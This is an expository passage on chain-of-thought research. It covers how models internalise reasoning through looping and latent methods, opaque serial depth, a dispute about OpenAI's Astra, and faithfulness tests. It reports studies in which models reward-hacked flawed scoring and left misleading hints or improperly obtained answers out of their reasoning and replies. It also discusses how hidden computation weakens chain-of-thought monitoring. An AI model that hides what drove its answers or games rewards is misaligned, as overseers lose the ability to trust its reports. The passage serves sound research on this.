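One of their examples is 12 × 34. The model first learns to write the partial products, 48 + 360, and then the answer, 408. Training next drops the first token of the working, then the second, and so on until only the answer is left. If *s* is the number of tokens removed so far, training minimises

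loss = −log P(working from token *s* + 1 onwards, answer | question)

In the multiplication experiments, the number of removed tokens, *s*, grew by eight with each pass through the training data. The working for two nine-digit numbers is 246 tokens long, so removing all of it took about 31 passes.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, as the percentage of products that were exactly right.

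| Digits in each number | With written steps | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

On nine-digit numbers, the model that skipped the steps was 11 times faster than the one that wrote them. On 11-digit numbers, it could not learn to work without any steps, but a version that wrote some of them got over 70% of the answers right and was four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

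The training is delicate. Each removal changes the task, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer, the part of the training software that adjusts the parameters using statistics from earlier updates. About 2% of the time, they also removed a few extra tokens to give the model some practice at the next stage. When they left out either precaution, accuracy on seven-digit numbers collapsed and never fully recovered. Training also failed when they removed 16 tokens at a time instead of eight. In one case, two training runs differed only in their random starting conditions, and only one succeeded.

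Removing the reasoning tokens from the end first worked much worse than removing them from the beginning, probably because the last steps depend on the earlier ones and the model has only a few positions left in which to compute them. In contrast, the model can spread the computation of the first steps over the whole question.

Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens because most of the steps, such as computing the partial products, don't have to be done in order. Training on answers alone probably fails here because, as in He and colleagues' clock task, it gives the model no information about the intermediate results. Gradual removal trains the model on those results first and then removes the text. It adds no layers, so it cannot raise a model's limit on serial tasks such as the cup game.

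On the school word problems of GSM8K, the method saved less of the accuracy. These figures are also in per cent.

| Model | With written steps | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 |

Writing out steps raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on word problems by 30 percentage points, and the model kept 13 of those points after it was trained to answer without written steps. Phi-3 kept only 3 of 46. Word problems are harder to internalize than long multiplication, possibly because each one needs its own plan, while long multiplication follows the same procedure every time. Mistral's 51% after this training was still higher than the 44% that GPT-4 scored at the time without steps. GPT-6 Astra has since scored much higher without steps after ordinary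 training.

### Feeding back numbers instead of a word

When a model writes a token, it reduces the long list of numbers from its last layer to a single choice from the vocabulary. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, left out that reduction. In their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), the list itself becomes the input to the next pass:

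ordinary writing: last layer's list → token → input to the next pass

Coconut: last layer's list → input to the next pass

A marker after the question switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of passes, another marker switches it back so that it can write its answer. On the pen problem, such a model could carry forward a list that represents 408 without writing the number.

Training again starts from full written solutions. The next stage replaces the first written step with one or two lists, and each later stage replaces one more step until none are left. Training scores only the remaining text, so the lists only have to help the model predict that text and don't have to encode the sentences they replace.

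Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle contains many statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to find a chain of them that leads to the right conclusion among many dead ends. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
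| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Stages, with pause tokens replacing the steps | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Stages, with nothing replacing the steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 points on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues argue that this is because a list of numbers can represent several options at once, while a written step commits the model to one. They tested this by making the model switch back to text early. In one puzzle, after a single list, the model gave its highest probability, 33%, to the concept "lempus". After two lists, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which is on a different branch.

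The last row of the table weakens that explanation. A model that went through the same stages with nothing in place of the steps scored 95.5%, so nearly all the improvement on ProsQA came from gradually removing the text. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be what limits models on these puzzles.

On GSM8K, the lists did help. Coconut scored 10 points higher than the version with pause tokens, which send no result back to the first layer. But Deng and colleagues' more gradual schedule reached 30.0% without lists, only four points below Coconut, and ordinary written steps still scored highest.

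Without the stages, Coconut did no better than training on answers only, so the model needed written solutions to learn to reason without them. Later methods give more guidance. *SIM-CoT* (2025) trains each hidden step separately, and CODI trains a model to match the internal numbers of one that writes its steps.

Work on these methods has been limited to small models. The largest in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which compares Coconut with CODI, has 4 billion parameters. One obstacle is training time. An ordinary model can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, because the text already exists. With Coconut, the model has to finish computing each list of numbers before it can start the next.

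### Running the same layers again

A model can also repeat some of its layers before it produces each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers (*P*) read the text, a block of four layers (*R*) runs *r* times, and two final layers (*C*) turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

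*e* = *P*(text)

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *r*

probabilities = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

The starting state *s*₀ is random. The block receives *e* in every loop, so each repetition of the calculation still depends on the question. With 32 loops, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of about 32, so users can choose how many loops the finished model runs.

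The benefit of extra loops depends on the task. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a text, mostly levels off after about eight loops. Accuracy on GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, continues to improve with more. Geiping and colleagues report improvements up to the computing load of a model with 50 billion parameters, though this doesn't mean that their model was as capable as one of that size.

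Saunshi and colleagues at Google found in 2025 that looping *k* layers *L* times did almost as well on many reasoning tasks as using *k* × *L* separate layers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026). Raschka describes another 2025 paper in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged. Storing facts takes parameters, and looping adds none. Looping might still help a model combine facts it already has, because a fact it recalls in one loop is available to the lower layers of the block in the next.

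Several models released since then loop through their layers only a few times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass improved accuracy only slightly and made training slower and less stable. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times.

Loops save the memory that extra parameters would need, but each pass through the layers still takes computation. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much as running 44 layers once. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every loop also delays the next token and normally increases the data a model stores about earlier tokens. A September 2026 study called SMELT, which Raschka also describes, compared looped and ordinary models with the same computation per token, number of parameters and storage. The looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well, a much smaller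 saving than the 50% to 90% that some press coverage mentions.

### Opaque serial depth

These methods differ in how much sequential computation a model can do without producing a readable intermediate step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the length of the longest such computation "opaque serial depth". Counting layers gives a rough measure of it. Most rows of the table describe a 12-layer model, and the layer counts stop at the first token of the answer.

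| How the model answers | Layers run in sequence | Longest stretch without text |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12 | 12 |
| Directly, after gradual removal of steps | 12 | 12 |
| After filler tokens in the prompt | 12 | 12 |
| After 24 tokens of written steps | 300 | 12 |
| After six Coconut lists | 84 | 84 |
| With 32 loops (Geiping and colleagues' model) | 132 | 132 |

Gradually removing the written steps during training only compresses the work, while Coconut and looping add depth. The extra depth lets a model handle longer serial tasks without writing out the steps, but a fixed number of vectors or loops still limits how long those tasks can be.

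Layers are an imprecise unit, because designs differ in what one layer does. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, imagine the model as a circuit whose gates each combine just two numbers, and count the gates on the longest path with no text along it. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research, the AI safety group where they work, gives this approximation:

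depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ *w*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17)

Here *w* is how many numbers the model keeps per token, *n* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding up *w* numbers two at a time takes about log₂ *w* rounds, as merging neighbouring moves did in the cup game. A 60-layer model with *w* = 8,192 and *n* = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. Running all the layers twice doubles the depth, and a hundred Coconut-style passes raise it to 516,000.

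According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years. But a model that writes text can still have a high depth. In the full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, the model writes tokens as usual but also passes its last layer's numbers on to the next token, so the hidden path can run through the entire reply.

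The measure depends on a model's design, and ordinary further training does not change it. A developer can therefore calculate it before training starts, but a model with a low depth may still do a lot of hidden work. GPT-2 Small has the same depth before and after Deng and colleagues' training, but it can multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps only after that training. Redwood Research so recommends using the measure alongside direct tests of what models can do without a chain of thought.

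### The dispute about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looping, in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that the technique applies to only part of the model. Astra still writes a chain of thought, since looping only adds computation before each token.

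OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called the reporting confused and said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that he did not deny that the models use recurrent depth. Raschka thinks Astra very likely loops some of its layers, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's statement. If the statement is right, Astra is very different from Geiping and colleagues' model, which turns 8 layers into 132.

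OpenAI's *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) links models' growing ability to do without written reasoning to improvements in the first stage of training. Raschka likewise credits Astra's performance mainly to better training methods and data. He doubts its shorter chains are a sign of looping, because more capable models generally need fewer tokens. For instance, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results.

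Other researchers think the design matters more than OpenAI suggests. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that Astra's 50% time horizon without reasoning is about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4. It concludes that OpenAI's depth figure is a poor guide to what a model can do without visible reasoning. Redwood Research calls the cause of the change in Astra unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

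Training alone can greatly improve a model's direct answers at the same depth, as it did for GPT-2 Small, so the gap between Astra and GPT-4 does not show that Astra is much deeper. For the same reason, OpenAI's figure is not a reason to be reassured about how much Astra works out unseen. The gap with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same year as Astra, is more suggestive, but the two may differ in size and training as well as in design. Separating these causes would require comparing two models that differ only in their loops.

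Whatever the cause, the more a model works out without writing it down, the less people can learn about its reasoning by reading its chain of thought.

### A model that writes nothing

Some commercial systems generate no text. TypeSafe AI released one, Jev, in early access on September 15, 2026. A developer sends Jev a description of a situation and a set of questions, such as which department should handle a customer's complaint. According to *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026), it returns choices, scores or yes/no answers, each with a probability, usually in 70 to 500 milliseconds. Input costs $0.042 per million tokens.

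*Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) describes Jev as essentially a text classifier, though far more general than programs built for a single task. Leading language models can do the same sorting but are slower and cost more. Jev suits narrow, repeated decisions for which written steps often add little.

TypeSafe has not explained how Jev works, but He and colleagues class it as a one-pass model, which would put it under the same limit as any other direct answer. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Circuits of fixed depth can count and add, so the limit does not explain these weaknesses, which more likely come from how TypeSafe trained or designed the model.

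## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Jev's answers cannot come from written steps, because it writes none. A model that does write steps may still ignore them when it answers. Its answer is causally dependent on the chain of thought if changing the chain changes the answer. If *A*(*q*, *c*) is the model's answer to a question *q* after a chain *c*, and *c*′ is an edited chain, then

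dependence = Pr[*A*(*q*, *c*′) ≠ *A*(*q*, *c*)]

The probability is taken over many questions and chains, and it can vary greatly with the kind of edit. The crudest edit is to erase the whole chain, which lowered Qwen3-32B's score on AIME by about 70 to 80 points. In the pen problem, an experimenter could instead delete everything after 408, or change 408 to 411, and a model's answer might change after only one of these edits.

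### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a set of such edits that later researchers have adapted. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains for each question, averaging four sentences each.

In the first test, early answering, the researchers cut each chain after each sentence in turn and had the model choose an option using only the text before the cut. They also had it answer with no chain. If the model picks the same option wherever the cut falls, the later sentences are not changing its answer.

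In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owns at least four. When the other model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%. That was not an option, so it chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer.

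The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed when the researchers cut or altered the chain, averaged over all the places where they did so, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Questions | Without chain | With chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
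| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Removing the whole chain of reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on AQuA, but in fewer than 10% on the three sets of science questions.

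A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning without being more accurate as a result. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. On HellaSwag, it lowered accuracy by almost five points.

In the third test, another model reworded the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the new wording. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the sets, so the original model was probably not storing useful information in its exact choice of words, where a human reader would miss it.

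### Easy questions and settled answers

If cutting the chain rarely changes the answer, the question may be easy. A model that can solve the pen problem in one pass will answer 133 with or without written steps. The other possibility is post-hoc reasoning, in which the answer, right or wrong, is already determined and the model writes text that supports it.

Accuracy without the chain helps to tell these apart. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without a chain, so a chain could correct few answers. On TruthfulQA, it got 41% of the questions wrong without a chain, yet cutting the chain seldom changed its answer. In many of these cases, it probably wrote several sentences supporting a wrong answer it would have given anyway.

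A model may also use its chain on an easy question without needing it. If an experimenter deletes its working on the pen problem, the model may solve the problem in one pass and still answer 133, even though changing 408 to 411 would have changed its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) points out that early answering shows whether the reasoning was necessary but not whether it influenced the answer.

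This may partly explain why mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on all eight sets. A mistake also pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, which a cut does not. But a model that corrects the mistake will keep its answer, so the test can miss that model's dependence on its written reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measuring only how often the answer differed with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On six sets, the 13-billion-parameter model also changed its answer more often than the smaller models, probably because they could not make good use of a chain of thought.

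The paper describes this as less faithful reasoning in larger models, but more of the questions are also easy for larger models. In a separate test on addition, answers depended less on the written reasoning as models grew, and more on it as the problems went from adding two numbers to adding 16. A fair comparison would therefore use questions that are equally hard for each model. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of one set of school word problems without steps, so its answers there would probably depend little on written reasoning, and much more on it in mathematics that takes the model thousands of tokens.

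### Following the answer through the chain

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Probe*, recorded which answer had the highest probability at each point in a model's reasoning. They tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024. Before the model wrote anything and after each sentence of its reasoning, they added "So, the answer is (" and measured the probability of each option. They then removed those words and let the model continue.

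If the same option led in every reading, the researchers counted the case as early answering. Several of the models did this on nearly half of the MMLU questions. LLaMA-2 7B answered early on an average of 51% of questions over all subjects, but on 34.6% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The share fell as school science questions got harder, from 74% for third-grade questions to 67% for ninth-grade ones.

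Answers that never changed were right more often than answers that did, generally by more than 20 percentage points. Models mostly changed their answers on hard questions, so this gap does not mean that changing an answer is harmful. When the written reasoning changed an answer, the change was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

A right answer is weak evidence that the chain before it is sound. GPT-4 checked the models' chains on the harder science questions and found at least one error in about 20% of those that led to a right answer. In one case, the model wrongly attributed a phenomenon mainly to the relation between the Earth and the Moon, which matched option A. Its confidence in the correct answer, option C, dropped sharply at that sentence, but it still chose C.

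The 20% covers all right answers, including those that the model had not settled on from the start. Some separate evidence on settled answers comes from a simple classifier that the researchers trained to detect faulty chains from the confidence readings alone. For LLaMA-2 7B, it missed 109 faulty chains, and in 89.9% of them the preferred answer had never changed. A model can thus make an error in its working without its confidence in the answer falling. However, the percentage does not show how common such cases are, because a classifier that used only confidence readings was bound to miss them.

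These models wrote short chains and were not reasoning models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its internal numbers. They also interrupted the chain and forced an answer, and they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the chain so far and report whether it had reached an answer.

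On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the chain, long before Gemini could find that answer in the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose over the chain differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

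When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% before the reasoning began and did not change. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in the correct answer for Python 2 reached 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions and switched to another answer.

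The Python example shows that an answer can still change after a confident early reading. Both papers track the model's preference without changing the chain. A model's reasoning may happen to confirm an early preference that it could have overturned. Only editing the chain can show whether different reasoning would have changed the answer.

### Which sentences and words matter

A reasoning model can write hundreds of sentences before it answers, so researchers have tried to find which sentences most affect the answer. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues cut the reasoning off just before a given sentence, then had the model write a different sentence and continue to an answer, repeating this many times. They compared these answers with those the model gave when it continued from the original sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected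 the answer more than those that carried out a calculation.

Removing a sentence and letting the model continue can make the sentence seem unimportant even when the answer depends on it. If an experimenter removes "17 × 24 = 408", the model will probably work out the product again and arrive at the same answer, which still depends on that number. A sentence that changes the plan is harder to replace, because the model may never produce that plan again.

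Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" when they check or reconsider something. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether two small DeepSeek models needed these words. They either told the model to use formal language and avoid a list of such words, or set the probability of the listed words to zero so that the model could not write them. The table gives first-attempt accuracy in per cent. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

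| Model and setting | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, unchanged | 28.0 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 78.6 |
| 1.5B, told to avoid the words | 33.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 78.2 |
| 1.5B, words blocked | 28.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 75.6 |
| 7B, unchanged | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| 7B, told to avoid the words | 61.6 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 87.7 |
| 7B, words blocked | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |

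Blocking the words did not lower the larger model's scores on three of the four sets, and lowered its GSM8K score by less than two points. The smaller model's AIME score fell by a third when the words were blocked, and by more than half when the model was only told to avoid them. Some of the gains may come from the limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, since a model that reconsiders less often is more likely to finish within it.

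Models could still check and revise their work without these words, so the test is weak evidence about whether checking matters. Boppana and colleagues found that checking usually occurs when the model is really uncertain. In DeepSeek-R1's chains on MMLU, steps that backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden insight were less than half as common when the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout.

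### Interfering inside the model

Other experiments change the model's internal activations, rather than the text, while it writes. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features whose activity differed most between prompts for step-by-step reasoning and prompts for a direct answer. They suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned step by step.

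Suppression lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average reply grew from 421 to 479 tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%, and replies shortened only from 458 to 401 tokens. Writing at length is therefore not enough to produce right answers. On GPQA Diamond, suppression raised accuracy slightly, from 18.8% to 21.7%, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Nearly all the GPQA replies without suppression were about 510 tokens long, so a length limit probably cut many of them off before they reached an answer.

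The same kind of feature can also start the reasoning. When the researchers boosted one at the first token of Llama-3.1-8B's reply, its GSM8K score under a prompt for direct answers rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, and its average reply grew from 17 tokens to 83. When the model had to restate the problem with words like "First" and "Therefore" but do no calculations, the feature was less active than under a direct prompt, so it was not simply responding to the style of step-by-step text.

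Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, interfered with only a few tokens at a time. They selected them by norm, the overall size of the list of numbers *h* that a layer holds for a token:

norm = √(*h*₁² + *h*₂² + … )

In the last quarter of the layers, the researchers shrank the lists with the largest norms to a tenth of their size. For comparison, they did the same for an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The results are percentages for Qwen3-14B on AIME and on the main GPQA set, which is larger than GPQA Diamond.

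| Tokens shrunk per layer | AIME, largest norms | AIME, random | GPQA, largest norms | GPQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 66.3 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.5% | 53.3 | 60.0 | 28.8 | 53.3 |
| 1% | 30.1 | 43.3 | 11.4 | 46.8 |

A few tokens matter far more than most, but not necessarily for reasoning. A GPQA score of 11.4%, far below what guessing would score, suggests that many replies never gave a usable answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find a total from which Alice gets a third, Bob gets a quarter of the rest, and Carol gets the remaining $60. With 271 of 2,048 tokens shrunk at random, the text filled with stray words and Chinese characters, but the model still reached the correct answer of $120. With 91 high-norm tokens shrunk, the text broke down into fragments and then rows of dollar signs.

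The comparison is also uneven, because shrinking a large list to a tenth removes more than shrinking a small one. Suppressing features gives better evidence about reasoning, because the model still wrote replies of about the same length. Neither experiment separates the written words from the computation behind them, since a change inside the model affects both what it writes and how it uses what it has written.

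### Learning from the wrong steps

Training experiments pose the strongest challenge to the idea that the steps matter because of what they mean. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before each path, the training text included a trace, a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to find it. Because the algorithm follows exact rules, a program could check every step of the traces the models wrote.

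When Stechly and colleagues trained models on correct reasoning traces for solving mazes, the models often wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. The researchers also trained models on unrelated traces taken from other mazes. These models kept much of their accuracy, and did better than models trained on correct traces on some unfamiliar types of maze. The researchers conclude that a trace can improve a model's answers without being meaningful reasoning, and warn against reading it as a record of thought.

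The experiment shows that training does not always require meaningful steps, but a model trained on meaningful steps may still use them. Training only on irrelevant traces does not reward a model for using their content. He, Fan and colleagues' models for the cup game were trained on correct running results and needed them. Even if other models can learn from meaningless steps, one has to edit a particular model's chain to find out whether that model uses it.

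The maze task also allows the model to work while it answers, because a path is a long series of moves and each move the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has to give the final row of cups in one token cannot do this. If its chain has nothing to do with the question, it cannot do better than the ceiling of the task.

A model's answer may also depend on the written reasoning even if the model interprets the text differently than people do. If a model always wrote 500 in place of 408 and read it back as 408, its answer would depend on the written number, but that number would mislead a human reader. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a related view by Levy and colleagues, who treat the written reasoning as a store for the state of a computation rather than as a message.

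Once the chain is complete, models do not seem to need it as a connected argument. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) gave eight model configurations finished chains to answer from. As in He, Fan and colleagues' tests, shuffling the sentences made little difference, but breaking them up lowered accuracy. Keeping the words in groups of three recovered much of the lost accuracy, so a short phrase such as "shop gets 133" may be all a model needs at that point.

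There is some evidence, however, that a model uses the words in their ordinary sense while it is still writing. Rewording by another model would probably destroy a private code, but it hardly affected accuracy in Lanham and colleagues' tests. In their television problem, changing 24% to 20% led the model to calculate 6%, which is correct if "20%" has its ordinary meaning.

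## Whether the written reasoning gives the real reasons

A model's answer can depend on every number in its chain of thought while the chain leaves out what decided the answer. Suppose the pen problem comes with a note claiming that 17 × 24 is 411. The right product is 408, but the model trusts the note and writes:

17 × 24 = 411, 411 − 9 = 402, 402 ÷ 3 = 134

If an experimenter changes 411 to 408 and lets the model continue, the model will probably answer 133, so its answer depends on the written reasoning. But anyone who reads only the written reasoning will conclude that the model is bad at multiplication, when it actually copied a number.

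Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reports what led the model to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires that the steps be sound, that the answer depend on them, and that they include everything that mattered. By that standard, reasoning that accurately records a model's mistake is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the written steps match the process that produced the answer, whether or not they are sound. The chain about the pens is unfaithful by both definitions because it omits the note.

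Researchers can rarely tell from a model's internal numbers what led it to an answer, so they add something to the prompt to influence the answer and check whether the model mentions it in its written reasoning.

### Slipping the model a hint

The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a different option.
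3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the model mentions the hint in its chain.

Turpin and colleagues pioneered this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As a hint, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question without mentioning the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, the models argued for that option in detail, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

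The answers may still have depended on the written reasoning, since a model that has just argued for B will choose B. In that case, the pattern determined which argument the model wrote, and through it the answer.

In April 2025, Anthropic published a version of the test for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or invented data about the question that included the answer. In one of the more troubling hints, Anthropic told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it.

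Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. For hints like the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were on average much longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. Both models also mentioned hints less often when the question was harder.

Anthropic expected that a model would report hints more often if it relied more on its chain of thought. To test this, it trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results. The rate at which the model mentioned hints rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

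A last experiment examined reward hacking, earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The hints pointed to wrong answers, and the scoring rewarded the model for choosing them. Claude learned to choose them on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of the scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, the model must pick which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points wrongly to fish. The model writes a long case for fish without mentioning the hint.

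This training did not reward the model for mentioning the hint. The hints were also so simple that the model did not need to work anything out. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of the study and notes that on harder tasks, a model might be unable to avoid writing down its real reasoning.

### The chain and the visible reply

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the chain of thought with the visible reply in 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young paired 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA with six kinds of misleading hint and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. A program then searched each chain of thought and each reply for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

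| Hint words in the chain | Hint words in the reply | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4 |
| Yes | No | 55.4 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 |
| No | No | 11.8 |

In more than half the cases, hint words appeared in the chain but not in the reply. The rate varied widely by model, from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B and 24% for DeepSeek-R1 to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 replies contained a hint word, although 93% of its chains did.

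The results also varied with the kind of hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the chain and the reply 59% of the time. When they used improperly obtained information, the hint words appeared only in the chain in 63% of cases. Young suggests that training on final answers alone teaches models to leave such things out of the reply, where they might look suspicious, but keep them in the chain, where they are useful. He did not test this hypothesis. A simpler partial explanation may be that replies are far shorter than chains and have less room to mention anything.

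In these results, nearly 88% of chains acknowledged the hint, compared with the 25% and 39% that Anthropic reported. The newer models may be more faithful, but much of the difference probably comes from how Young counted acknowledgments. His program accepted any single word from a list, so it would count a chain that mentions the professor and then claims to ignore the advice. Some of the listed words, including "source", "pattern", "sequence" and "evaluation", could easily appear in thousands of tokens about biology or physics without any connection to the hint.

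A language model that reads the whole chain judges faithfulness better than a search for listed words does, but different judges give different results. In other work, Young found that the choice of method alone can change a measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage points. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one such comparison, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though it used only hints about what the user believes.

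Outsiders cannot read the full reasoning chains of the leading closed models. If these models resemble the ones Young tested, their replies alone will often contain no sign of what influenced the answer.

### The same answer to opposite questions

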